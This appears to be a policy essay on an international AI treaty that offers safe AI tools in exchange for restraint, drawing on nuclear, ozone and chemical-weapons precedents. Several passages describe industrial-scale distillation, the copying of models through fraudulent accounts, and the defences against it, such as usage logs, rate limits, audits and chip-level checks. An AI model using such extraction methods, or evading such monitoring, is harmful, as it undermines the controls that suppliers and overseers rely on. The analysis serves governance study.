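The US government largely agrees with the companies. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and described distillation as the core of their strategy. The three agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. At least one of their dates looks wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

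China's commerce ministry replied that the accusation had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that the American complaints are an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

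Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has some interest in a high count, but it can also see the traffic much better than outsiders can. The figures measure how much the companies collected, not how much it helped them. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), 151 million answers would contain 151 billion tokens. Some of the largest known training sets have more than 15 trillion, so the answers would amount to about 1% of such a set. Distillation on this scale probably improves a model that a company has already built at great expense, so it would help Velden much more than Pelos.

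A narrow tool also limits what a copier can learn. Velden could use a protein system's answers to learn how to design proteins, but not how to write software or plan research. A general model's answers can teach all of these, and those who copied Anthropic's models mostly sought coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Hosted access is therefore a better safeguard for the tools a tool-only treaty permits than for the general models it bans.

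Even so, if Velden had a copy of the protein system, Ostra would lose the two main advantages of hosting it. Velden could keep using the copy after Ostra closed its accounts, and the copy would probably lack Ostra's filters. Anthropic argues that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, which inspectors could count. But a specialised protein model might be small enough to train on unmonitored hardware.

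### Slowing the copier down

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop the copying. Under a treaty, Velden would be a legitimate customer, so it would not need fake accounts, and its copying could look like the work of many honest laboratories.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that making a useful copy of the system takes a million of its designs, and Ostra allows each laboratory 2,000 a month. One laboratory would need almost 42 years to collect enough. But if Velden's government pools the results from 200 laboratories, it will have enough in about eleven weeks. A limit of 20,000 a month for the whole country would make this take just over four years, by which time the copied system would be out of date. Each laboratory would still get 100 designs a month. In OpenAI's first round of protein tests, 26 designs gave a 95% chance of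 at least one that bound. At that success rate, 100 designs would be enough for almost four targets.

Ostra could also make each answer less useful to a copier. It might return only the final protein sequences and withhold the scores that show how the system ranked the alternatives. The three American agencies go further and advise companies to subtly alter their answers when they suspect malicious copying. This may be reasonable for a chatbot accessed through a fraudulent account, but it would be reckless for a medical tool, because Velden might put a deliberately weakened antibody into a clinical trial. Velden could also fairly complain that Ostra had sabotaged the technology it promised.

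A national limit does not stop Velden from getting designs through other members. If Pelos has the same protein system, it could sell its saved results to Velden. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that companies find it harder to stop rivals from buying other people's conversations than from querying a model directly. Ostra would need a rule against passing on saved results.

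Nuclear supply agreements already contain such a rule. American law requires recipients to promise peaceful use, accept IAEA safeguards and protect nuclear material from theft. They must also get consent before enriching, reprocessing or passing on what they receive, as New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains. An AI version might require Ostra's consent before Velden trained a model on the system's outputs or gave them to another state. But outputs would be easier to pass on secretly than a reactor, since a million protein designs would fit on a memory stick.

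### When the recipient needs help to use the tool

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States helped other nuclear powers protect their weapons from accidents, theft and unauthorised use, and found that this depended heavily on how complex the technology was. Countries could share simple devices by explaining the idea and leaving the other side to build its own. Sharing complex devices required close contact between engineers, which risked exposing secrets.

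The permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code, illustrates the difference. Early versions were fairly simple, and in the 1960s U.S. officials could describe the principle to the Soviet Union without revealing how American warheads worked. Later versions were built deep into the warhead, so a useful explanation might have given away parts of the warhead's design. When China asked for help with these locks in the 1990s, the United States refused.

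Closer cooperation was sometimes possible. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on warhead safety and security from 1994 to 2005. They agreed in advance on what they could discuss, and focused on procedures and general techniques rather than particular designs. A similar exchange between American and Chinese laboratories also began in 1994 but ended in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese spying.

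RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of these locks to AI. Helping China make its AI safer might make the United States safer, but technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable. RAND suggests it may be wiser to avoid technical matters and cooperate on managing risks and reporting incidents.

Ding's finding suggests that a tool is easiest to share with a rival if it works on arrival. Protein chemistry is the same in Velden as in Ostra, so a hosted protein system needs little adjustment, although Velden's laboratories must still know how to make and test the designs. But if Ostra trained a diagnostic tool on images from new scanners and Pelos has old ones, the tool may miss tumours there that it would have caught in Ostra. Dennis and colleagues note a similar problem with language models, which developers have mostly optimised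 for English.

Pelos could send its scans to Ostra, which would retrain the tool on its own computers and keep the weights, but this would expose patients' records. If Ostra handed over the weights instead, the records could stay in Pelos, but someone there would need to know how to retrain a model, and Ostra might have to send engineers to teach them. Ostra could accept this because a diagnostic tool has little potential for harm and Pelos is not a rival.

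Chip design is a much harder case. A tool for Velden's factories would need details of how they make chips, which Velden would want to keep secret. To adapt the tool, Ostra's engineers would have to explain how it worked, which would teach a near rival about a technology that could help it build a banned system. Even if Ostra offered only hosted access at first, Velden could honestly report that the tool did not work well and ask for the engineers. Each repair would give Velden more of the knowledge that hosting was meant to keep from it.

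Suppliers can sometimes avoid this by separating the useful part of a technology from the dangerous part. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, helped countries build ground stations to send and receive signals, but kept launches under central control because a launch site for satellites could also launch missiles. Its engineers first taught people to run the stations through general workshops, but as the equipment became more complex, operators needed help tailored to their own stations. That was tolerable because even a thorough understanding of a ground station did not give a country a missile. Ostra could similarly train Velden's doctors and laboratory staff without teaching anyone how to train models.

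### Checking how the recipient uses a tool

Suppliers use end-use checks to look for misuse after they have delivered a technology. For hosted AI, the most developed form is the usage log, which records who asked for what and when. Anthropic already uses automated systems to search its traffic for signs of copying. Tens of thousands of similar prompts asking for careful data analysis look suspicious when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts, even though a single such prompt looks innocent.

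In an audit, inspectors would examine a sample of the work. American export officials already visit some foreign buyers to check on controlled goods, but no international body does similar checks on the use of AI. Suppose Velden runs 2,000 protein-design jobs a month and inspectors read 50 at random. If 20 of the jobs are improper, and the inspectors can recognise them, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. They would need to read nearly 220 to raise this to 90%. If only one job is improper, reading 50 gives them a 2.5% chance of finding it. Audits are therefore a reasonable check against large-scale copying but a very poor one against the design of a single poison, for which Ostra would have to screen every request.

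Limits built into chips would be the most useful check if Velden had its own copy of a tool or its own computers, since Ostra would then have no logs. Such limits exist only in part. Nvidia's H100 chips can encrypt the data they are processing and produce a signed report of their own configuration, which helps a distant user confirm that nobody has tampered with them. Under a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, chips would also enforce an agreed rule themselves, such as a limit on the size of a training run. No manufacturer is known to sell chips that do this for a treaty. These limits could prevent a forbidden training run more easily than a harmful protein design, because blocking the design would require the chip to determine what the protein does.

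Velden would object that a supplier who can check for misuse can also spy. Velden's requests might reveal which infections its army was vaccinating against and which drugs its companies hoped to patent. The distillation disputes show how much a host can learn. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. It also alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. Some of these conversations contained sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If so, Anthropic, an American company, received Chinese officials' secrets without stealing them.

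Members could give the logs to an international agency instead of Ostra, or have the agency host the system in a third country. The agency would see Velden's requests, and Ostra would hear only about suspected violations. Ostra would then have to trust the agency to protect the weights, and Velden would have to trust it not to employ Ostra's spies.

Encryption might reduce the need to trust the agency. Velden could send its requests to a sealed part of the computer where the host could not read them. A filter inside would refuse dangerous targets and report only that it had refused. But Velden would want to inspect the filter to check that it did not secretly leak requests, and Ostra would worry that the inspection would teach Velden how to get around the filter.

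Velden's suspicion would be reasonable. In the 2000s, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, promoted a method of generating random numbers for encryption, and international and American standards bodies adopted it. The US standards agency withdrew its support in 2014, after reports that the NSA had designed the method with a back door. Ostra could partly reassure Velden by letting its experts examine the filter's code on Ostra's premises and confirm that the same code was running on the host's machines. Ostra could also leave low-risk tools unmonitored. For example, Velden's navy would not want Ostra to know where it needed a storm forecast, so Ostra could give it the weather model.

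## Withholding the tools from states that stay outside

If Ostra sells its tools to anyone who pays, they give Velden no reason to sign a treaty. Velden will compare what it would have as a member with what it would have outside, so an offer makes joining more attractive only if it includes something Velden could not get as an outsider.

In the earlier example with made-up numbers, Ostra's safer package was worth 8 to Velden and the temptation to start a banned programme was 5.5, so Velden had no reason to leave. Suppose someone releases a free model that does part of the same work, worth 3 to Velden. Membership then adds only 5, and Velden leaves. Better inspections would not deter it from cheating either, because if the only penalty is losing the tools, Velden would lose only 5 even if it were certain to be caught, which is less than the temptation.

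Velden might also get similar tools from a rival supplier that sets no conditions, or buy them from companies in the treaty's member states. Members could block those companies' sales with export laws, but a rival supplier would have to agree to withhold its tools.

Members may not want to withhold the safest tools. Refusing Pelos a tumour detector until it signs would let patients die for the sake of a negotiation. Members would readily withhold a tool for finding software flaws from outsiders, but they would hesitate to give it to Velden even if Velden joined. The best tools to withhold are valuable, fairly safe and not urgently needed, such as new ones for designing industrial materials.

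### The nuclear suppliers' group

In the nuclear treaty's early years, a state lost little by staying out. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, a non-member, up to eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. India's nuclear test in 1974 had already alarmed other suppliers. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and they published common guidelines in 1978.

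The guidelines required inspection of whatever a supplier sold, but not of the rest of the buyer's nuclear programme. Canada and the United States required that too, on their own, and lost business to suppliers that did not. In 1979 Argentina, another non-member, chose a West German reactor over a much cheaper Canadian one, largely because Canada wanted inspectors in all of Argentina's nuclear facilities. After a 1978 American law cut off fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, France took over the supply, followed later by China and Russia.

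In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, all members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to supply only buyers that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. For most buyers, the easiest way to meet this condition was to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such conditions helped draw states into the treaty, as Gibbons found in case studies, but the suppliers took 18 years after India's 1974 nuclear test to agree on a common one.

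India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It built its own reactors, mostly adapted from a Canadian design, and by 2008 it was so short of uranium that they were running at about half their capacity. Exclusion therefore hurt India, but its government valued its nuclear weapons more than access to nuclear trade.

The suppliers gave in first, exempting India from the 1992 condition in September 2008. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to inspectors and kept to its moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States had pushed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner in balancing China and its companies hoped to sell reactors to India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had doubts and could each have blocked the exemption, since the group decides by consensus, but they eventually dropped their objections.

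Pakistan asked for the same exemption that India had received from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and did not get it. China sold Pakistan more reactors anyway, arguing that an agreement made before China joined the group in 2004 already covered them. An AI treaty could face similar trouble. Ostra would be tempted to make an exception for a large, friendly state, and Velden could then claim one for a friend of its own.

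### The ozone treaty's fund and trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of combining an offer with exclusion. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990 members could not import these chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members. They also stopped importing refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs from non-members. These bans would leave a state outside the treaty without suppliers of CFCs, or without customers if it had its own CFC factories.

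China and India wanted more than the chance to avoid these penalties. Few of their people had refrigerators yet, and both governments expected demand to grow quickly. In 1990 members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and members promised to transfer the substitute technologies on fair terms. Every UN member state has now joined.

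The fund's budgets since 1991 add up to more than $5 billion, or roughly $150 million a year. The IAEA spent about that yearly amount on technical help in 2024, so unusually generous funding does not explain the protocol's success.

Some states seem to have responded mainly to the trade limits. South Korea, whose companies exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992 although it received no money from the fund. Taiwan cannot join UN treaties, but members may trade with a non-member that meets the protocol's own limits on chemicals, and Taiwan cut its use of CFCs to qualify. A similar clause in an AI treaty would reward restraint even from a government that refused to sign.

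The CFC case may not transfer well, mainly because good substitutes for CFCs were available or on the way. A state that stayed outside would have kept an outdated coolant and lost its export markets, while a state outside a tool-only treaty might end up with a general AI system more capable than all the tools members were withholding. The fund could also calculate what it owed, because an engineer can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can put a comparable figure on giving up general AI.

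No great power tried to win allies by supplying cheap CFCs to countries that refused to sign the Montreal Protocol. Customs officers could also test cylinders of gas, although smugglers still brought in a good deal of CFCs during the 1990s. AI models are harder to control because anyone with an internet connection can download one that has been openly released. Advanced chips are more like CFCs, since they are physical goods and few companies can make them.

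### Weaker promises in the chemical and biological conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a similar clause for biology. Neither treaty sets up anything like the Multilateral Fund or specifies how much help a member should receive or from whom.

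Since 2000, the chemical convention has barred its members from trading with non-members in certain chemicals that have both industrial and weapons uses. In 1997, American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention days before it came into force. The companies' warning was only one of several arguments for ratifying, but it suggests that trade limits can influence a leading state whose industry needs foreign customers.

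The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable trade limits, yet nearly every state has joined. This is weak evidence that its promise of cooperation attracted them, because membership requires little. Members give up weapons that most of them never wanted, and no inspectors check compliance. An AI treaty that offered only tools as an incentive would require much more of a near rival.

Members of the chemical and biological weapons conventions also complain that joining did not free them from export controls. The Australia Group, an informal body of supplier states formed in 1985, coordinates controls on chemicals and biological equipment. These controls can apply to members of the conventions as well as outsiders. Suppliers have good reason to restrict members, since the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme while belonging to the biological convention. But if Velden faced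 the same restrictions inside a treaty as outside, it would gain little by joining.

### What the United States offers

The United States came close to making access to AI chips conditional in January 2025. The Biden administration's diffusion rule divided countries into three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. Close allies could buy almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of up to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if they signed an agreement with Washington.

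The larger allocation gave governments a reason to negotiate, but Washington wanted protection for American technology in return, rather than limits on AI development. The rule also did not mention that a country might move up into the favoured group, and exclusion gives a state a reason to change its behaviour only if it can see how to end the exclusion. The Carnegie Endowment recommended stating explicitly that countries could move up, partly so that the rule would not look like a permanent exclusion of the Global South.

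The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect, and later set up a programme to promote American exports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies whose AI packages its diplomats will offer to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the programme's label for ordinary commercial AI.) Each package covers everything from hardware to applications. Packages that buyers choose get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. The programme does not require buyers to limit their own AI development.

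American officials describe the programme as part of a contest with China. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that it drew three times as many applications as the government had expected, and that a Commerce Department official spoke of "a race America has to win". In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their criticism applies even more strongly to a treaty, because if Pelos can already buy the package, offering it the same package cannot persuade it to accept inspections.

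When the United States asks for something in return for chips, it is seldom restraint in AI. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In July 2026 it relaxed chip controls for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline carried by MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

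On the day it named the 33 groups, the Commerce Department also issued a rule meant to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from using American chips in data centres abroad. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the commerce secretary considers more likely than most to let chips leak elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). These controls show that a government can withhold chips from outsiders. But a buyer in Brazil needs to satisfy Washington about where the chips will go, and Brazil could do that and still train the largest model it could afford.

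### What China offers

China's main multilateral offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including ministers from Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Brazil, Russia and Serbia are also founding members (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

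The organisation's goals include wider access to AI technologies and services, common technical standards and support for open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Its first priority is to help developing countries build their AI abilities through training, joint research and technical cooperation. Sun and Zhou (2026) report in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that membership will not affect a country's work with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. China is therefore offering cooperation without asking for restraint, though the organisation is too new for anyone to know how much technology its members will get.

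The membership already shows how a second supplier weakens exclusion. Iran and Sudan signed at the end of July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and Cuba was among the first 29. All three are under an American arms embargo. Brazil and Indonesia, which now need American licences for advanced chips, are also members. China cannot yet match the best American chips, so these countries still lose something when Washington denies them those chips. But they can get capable Chinese models, which have been becoming more popular abroad partly because they are cheap.

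In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of some methods for designing advanced AI chips, and of the core technology in large models trained on sensitive national data and in agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

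If China adopts the draft unchanged, foreigners will find it harder to obtain the technology behind some Chinese systems, but the exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

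Exclusion under a tool-only treaty would have to cover use of the tools as well as the methods for training them. If Pelos could use a good Chinese protein-design service over the internet, it would not matter much that Beijing kept the training methods secret. China may yet restrict foreign access too. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials had discussed such restrictions on the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

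Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, make it harder to withhold AI from outside states, even if both governments cooperate. Both American and Chinese companies release them, so the problem does not depend on Chinese policy alone. Members could forbid new releases, but outsiders would keep the models already released, and members would give up one of the cheapest ways of spreading AI's benefits. A ban would add to the value of membership only gradually, as the old models fell behind.

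### A certificate for access to AI markets

Export controls usually depend on one government's foreign policy. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes an International AI Organization to decide which countries have earned access. It would certify that a country's regulations met minimum standards and that its regulators enforced them. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* also combines benefits with controls, but certification would give governments a more definite test of which countries qualify.

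Under certification, participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs to those countries. Suppliers would adopt a "no undercut" policy, as they do in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and similar bodies, so that a buyer refused by one supplier could not go to another. This would prevent deals like West Germany's sale to Argentina.

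The standards might require a licence to train models with more than 10^24 operations, and another to run a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Miotti's treaty and the superintelligence agreement would ban training above the same threshold, whereas Trager and colleagues would allow it under supervision. Members of a tool-only treaty could keep the certification system but change the standard, so that countries would have to enforce the ban to be certified.

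Under most international agreements, it is hard to get states to punish a violator, because each would rather leave that to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. To keep its own certificate, a country would need laws restricting AI trade with uncertified countries. Punishment would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. This method already works in some areas of maritime regulation.

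Developing countries could join cheaply, especially if the organisation monitored companies for them. The organisation or a separate body would also share safe AI technologies, so certification would bring access to these as well as relief from trade limits.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but probably could not tell whether a car company had used an uncertified model to design the brakes. Software is even harder to stop at a border, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. The ban would work best on cloud services and on products that visibly depend on AI, such as driverless cars. Controls on chip exports would probably be more effective than the import ban.

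The scheme also covers only civilian AI, because the proposal treats systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services as a separate and harder problem. Under a tool-only treaty, Velden could therefore keep a perfect certificate for its companies while its army trained a general system.

### When two leading states compete for partners

Certification is most vulnerable if a large market stays outside. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, or perhaps even one, others could stop enforcing the rules. They also note that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over nuclear power or aviation.

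Suppose Velden has caught up enough to sell good tools of its own, and Ostra leads a certified group that Velden has not joined. Ostra's tools and markets are worth 10 a year to Pelos, and meeting the group's standards costs Pelos 3. Velden sells to anyone without conditions. But if Pelos joins Ostra's group, it has to cut its AI trade with Velden, because certification requires enforcement.

| Situation | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Pelos's choice |
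|---|---|---|---|
| Velden also withholds its tools from outsiders | At least 7 | 0 | Joins |
| Velden's offer is worth 5 | 7 | 5 | Joins |
| Velden raises its offer to 8 | 7 | 8 | Stays out |
| Ostra responds by waiving the standards | 10 | 8 | Joins without restraint |

The rule that makes punishment automatic helps Ostra in the first case and hurts it in the third. When both leaders enforce the standards, Pelos has no other supplier. When they compete, the rule forces Pelos to choose one of them, and it may choose the one that asks for less. Ostra could improve its tools to win Pelos back, but dropping the standards would be easier and quicker. That would win back a customer without helping the treaty. The American and Chinese offers of 2026 look much like this last case, since both governments are seeking partners and neither asks them to limit AI development.

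Competition between the leaders also increases the package needed to bring a state in. If both leaders withhold their tools, any package worth more than 3 is enough for Pelos, but if Velden offers tools worth 8, Ostra's package has to be worth more than 11. Over time, exclusion may also create new competitors. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that severe American limits on chip sales, even to allies, could give other countries a strong reason to help China's chip industry. Suppliers' refusals similarly pushed India to build its own reactors.

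Withholding the tools would put even less pressure on Velden than on Pelos, because Velden can make most of them itself, though Ostra might still have better chips to withhold. American chip controls have helped keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, but they have also encouraged China to develop its own chips, and they have not produced an agreement to limit AI.

The two leaders would therefore have to agree with each other before they could use exclusion to bring in other states. Rivals can reach such agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because neither wanted more states to have the bomb. The United States and China may similarly both want to keep some AI from others. China's commerce ministry wants its controls to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and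 American officials also worry about hacking. A short common list of such systems would be a realistic start, but it would deny outsiders only the most dangerous tools. To give Pelos a reason to sign, both governments would also have to stop selling it some of the safe and profitable ones.

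## Making promised access dependable

A tool that Ostra can switch off at any time is safer for Ostra to share but worth less to Velden, which cannot safely build anything important around it. This conflict is especially severe with hosted access.

Suppose Velden's hospitals take 20,000 chest scans a day and employ 400 radiologists, who can each read 50 a day. Ostra offers a hosted diagnostic tool that reads the scans faster and misses fewer tumours. For the first year or two, losing the tool would only be a nuisance, because the radiologists could go back to reading every scan. But Velden no longer needs so many radiologists, so it trains fewer, and after ten years it has 150. If Ostra then cuts off the tool, Velden's doctors can read only 7,500 scans a day. The other 12,500 go onto a waiting list that reaches 375,000 within a month, and training more radiologists takes years.

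This could happen even if Ostra is not hostile. Its parliament could pass a new export law, or the company that runs the tool could go bankrupt or retire the version that Velden's doctors had tested. Ostra could also exploit Velden's dependence without cutting off access, by mentioning the hospitals during a trade dispute.

If Velden had its own copy, its hospitals would be safe from a cutoff, but Ostra would have little to withdraw if Velden broke the treaty. Ostra would give up little by handing over a diagnostic tool, because the tool can do little harm and Ostra might hesitate to punish patients for their government's actions. A protein-design system is far more dangerous to hand over, but a vaccine programme that relied on it would be as vulnerable to a cutoff as the hospitals. Nuclear suppliers and their customers have struggled with this problem since the 1960s.

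### Fuel for the Tarapur reactors

In 1963 the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium that two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, would need for thirty years. India promised to use only American fuel there, to keep it out of weapons, and not to reprocess it without American consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, other American nuclear cooperation agreements reportedly contain no comparable fuel guarantee.

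In 1978, four years after India's nuclear test, Congress barred fuel exports to countries without nuclear weapons status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. The law gave them a grace period of about two years. India refused to accept the inspections. The Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records Foreign Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao's argument that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963.

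Fuel deliveries to India's Tarapur nuclear plant became unreliable before anyone formally refused them. State Department papers in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) show that by September 1978, late shipments had forced the plant to run below capacity, although even full output would not have met the region's demand for electricity. By August 1979 the plant had almost no fresh fuel left. In May 1980 the American nuclear regulator rejected two export applications. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate came within two votes of trying to stop him, but only one of the two shipments arrived.

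American officials disagreed about what a cut-off would achieve. Senator Abraham Ribicoff warned that if India got its fuel, other countries would demand exemptions too. The State Department replied that India would consider itself free of its promises if the fuel stopped. It might reprocess the used fuel or remove the reactors from international inspection, which no country had ever done. A cut-off would also strengthen those in India who wanted to make all their own fuel. The used fuel at Tarapur contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, which Henry Rowen of Stanford University called "a kind of hostage". Dependence therefore gave India some leverage over its supplier. Velden could acquire similar leverage if it had saved thousands of protein designs that only the agreement stopped it from misusing.

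In 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the fuel supply on the 1963 terms. France then asked for safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, and India objected. During the dispute, Piloo Mody, a member of the Indian parliament, called the government's faith in the old agreement "somewhat childish" and urged it to arrange a domestic supply. French fuel arrived in May 1983. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* later argued that the United States should use the threat of suspending French deliveries as leverage before the agreement expired. France ended its supply in 1993, which some Indian officials took as pressure to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993).

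Tarapur shows that even an explicit guarantee can fail when a later legislature disagrees with it. It also shows that a second supplier can preserve both a bargain and its conditions, since France supplied the fuel under the old restrictions. But finding that supplier took years, partly because India had promised to buy from only one.

When India negotiated a new agreement with the United States in the 2000s, it sought better protection. The United States said it would support an Indian fuel reserve to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies failed anyway, the two governments would call on countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. Critics worried that these assurances would protect India from the consequences of another nuclear test. In 2008, a spokesperson for India's ruling party said a reserve would keep the reactors running if other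 countries halted cooperation because of a test. President Bush told Congress that the assurances were political commitments and not legally binding. The State Department added that they would no longer apply if the United States ended the agreement because of a test.

### Reactors for North Korea

North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a year and a half of crisis followed. The deal that ended the crisis matched deliveries to North Korea's restraint in stages, as set out in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994).

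| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one to three months | Freezes its plutonium reactors and related plants under inspection | Begin oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| Once much of the reactor project is complete | Lets inspectors settle how much plutonium it made in the past | Deliver the key nuclear components afterwards |
| Completion, with a target date of 2003 | Finishes dismantling the frozen plants | Finish two power reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts |

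The United States promised to arrange the project but relied on others to pay for most of it. South Korea and Japan financed the reactors through an international consortium called KEDO, and the United States was the largest contributor to the oil. By 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on its oil deliveries, and North Korea had begun maintenance work at its plutonium separation plant, according to a U.S. Senate hearing. KEDO broke ground for the reactors only in August 2001 and poured the first concrete a year later, when it could no longer have finished the first reactor before 2008.

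The deal collapsed soon afterwards. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. KEDO stopped its oil shipments in November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced it would restart the frozen plants. In January 2003 it declared it was leaving the treaty. KEDO ended the reactor project in May 2006, blaming North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to do what the supply agreement required.

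Chang (2006), who chaired KEDO's board, gives a fuller explanation in *The Unfinished Project*: the Bush administration had opposed the reactors before the enrichment evidence appeared, Japanese voters were angry about North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens, and South Koreans resented paying most of the bill. The partners had spent $1.5 billion on a project that was 35% complete. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* quotes John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, describing the enrichment evidence as "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the deal.

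Both sides therefore failed to do what they had promised. The delays gave North Korea a public reason to resume its weapons work, as PBS (2003) reported, though they don't excuse its secret enrichment programme. The agreement still kept the plutonium plants frozen for eight years. One former American ambassador estimated that North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003, while Chang puts the figure at several tens.

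The staging limited what each side lost. The partners never delivered the key nuclear components, and North Korea never dismantled its old plants, so it could restart them soon after the oil stopped. An AI treaty that only paused Velden's large data centres would have the same weakness. The reactors also took so long to build that new governments had time to turn against them. Ostra could avoid this by offering existing tools, available within weeks, rather than promising a data centre ten years from now.

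In 2005 South Korea offered to send 2 million kilowatts of electricity across the border in place of the reactors, which would have had about the same capacity. North Korea kept asking for the reactors. Chang attributes this to its desperate need for energy, but the power line would have met that need too. A more likely reason is that South Korea could have switched off the line instantly, while a reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel. North Korea may also have wanted the prestige of reactors, or the plutonium in their used fuel.

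### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

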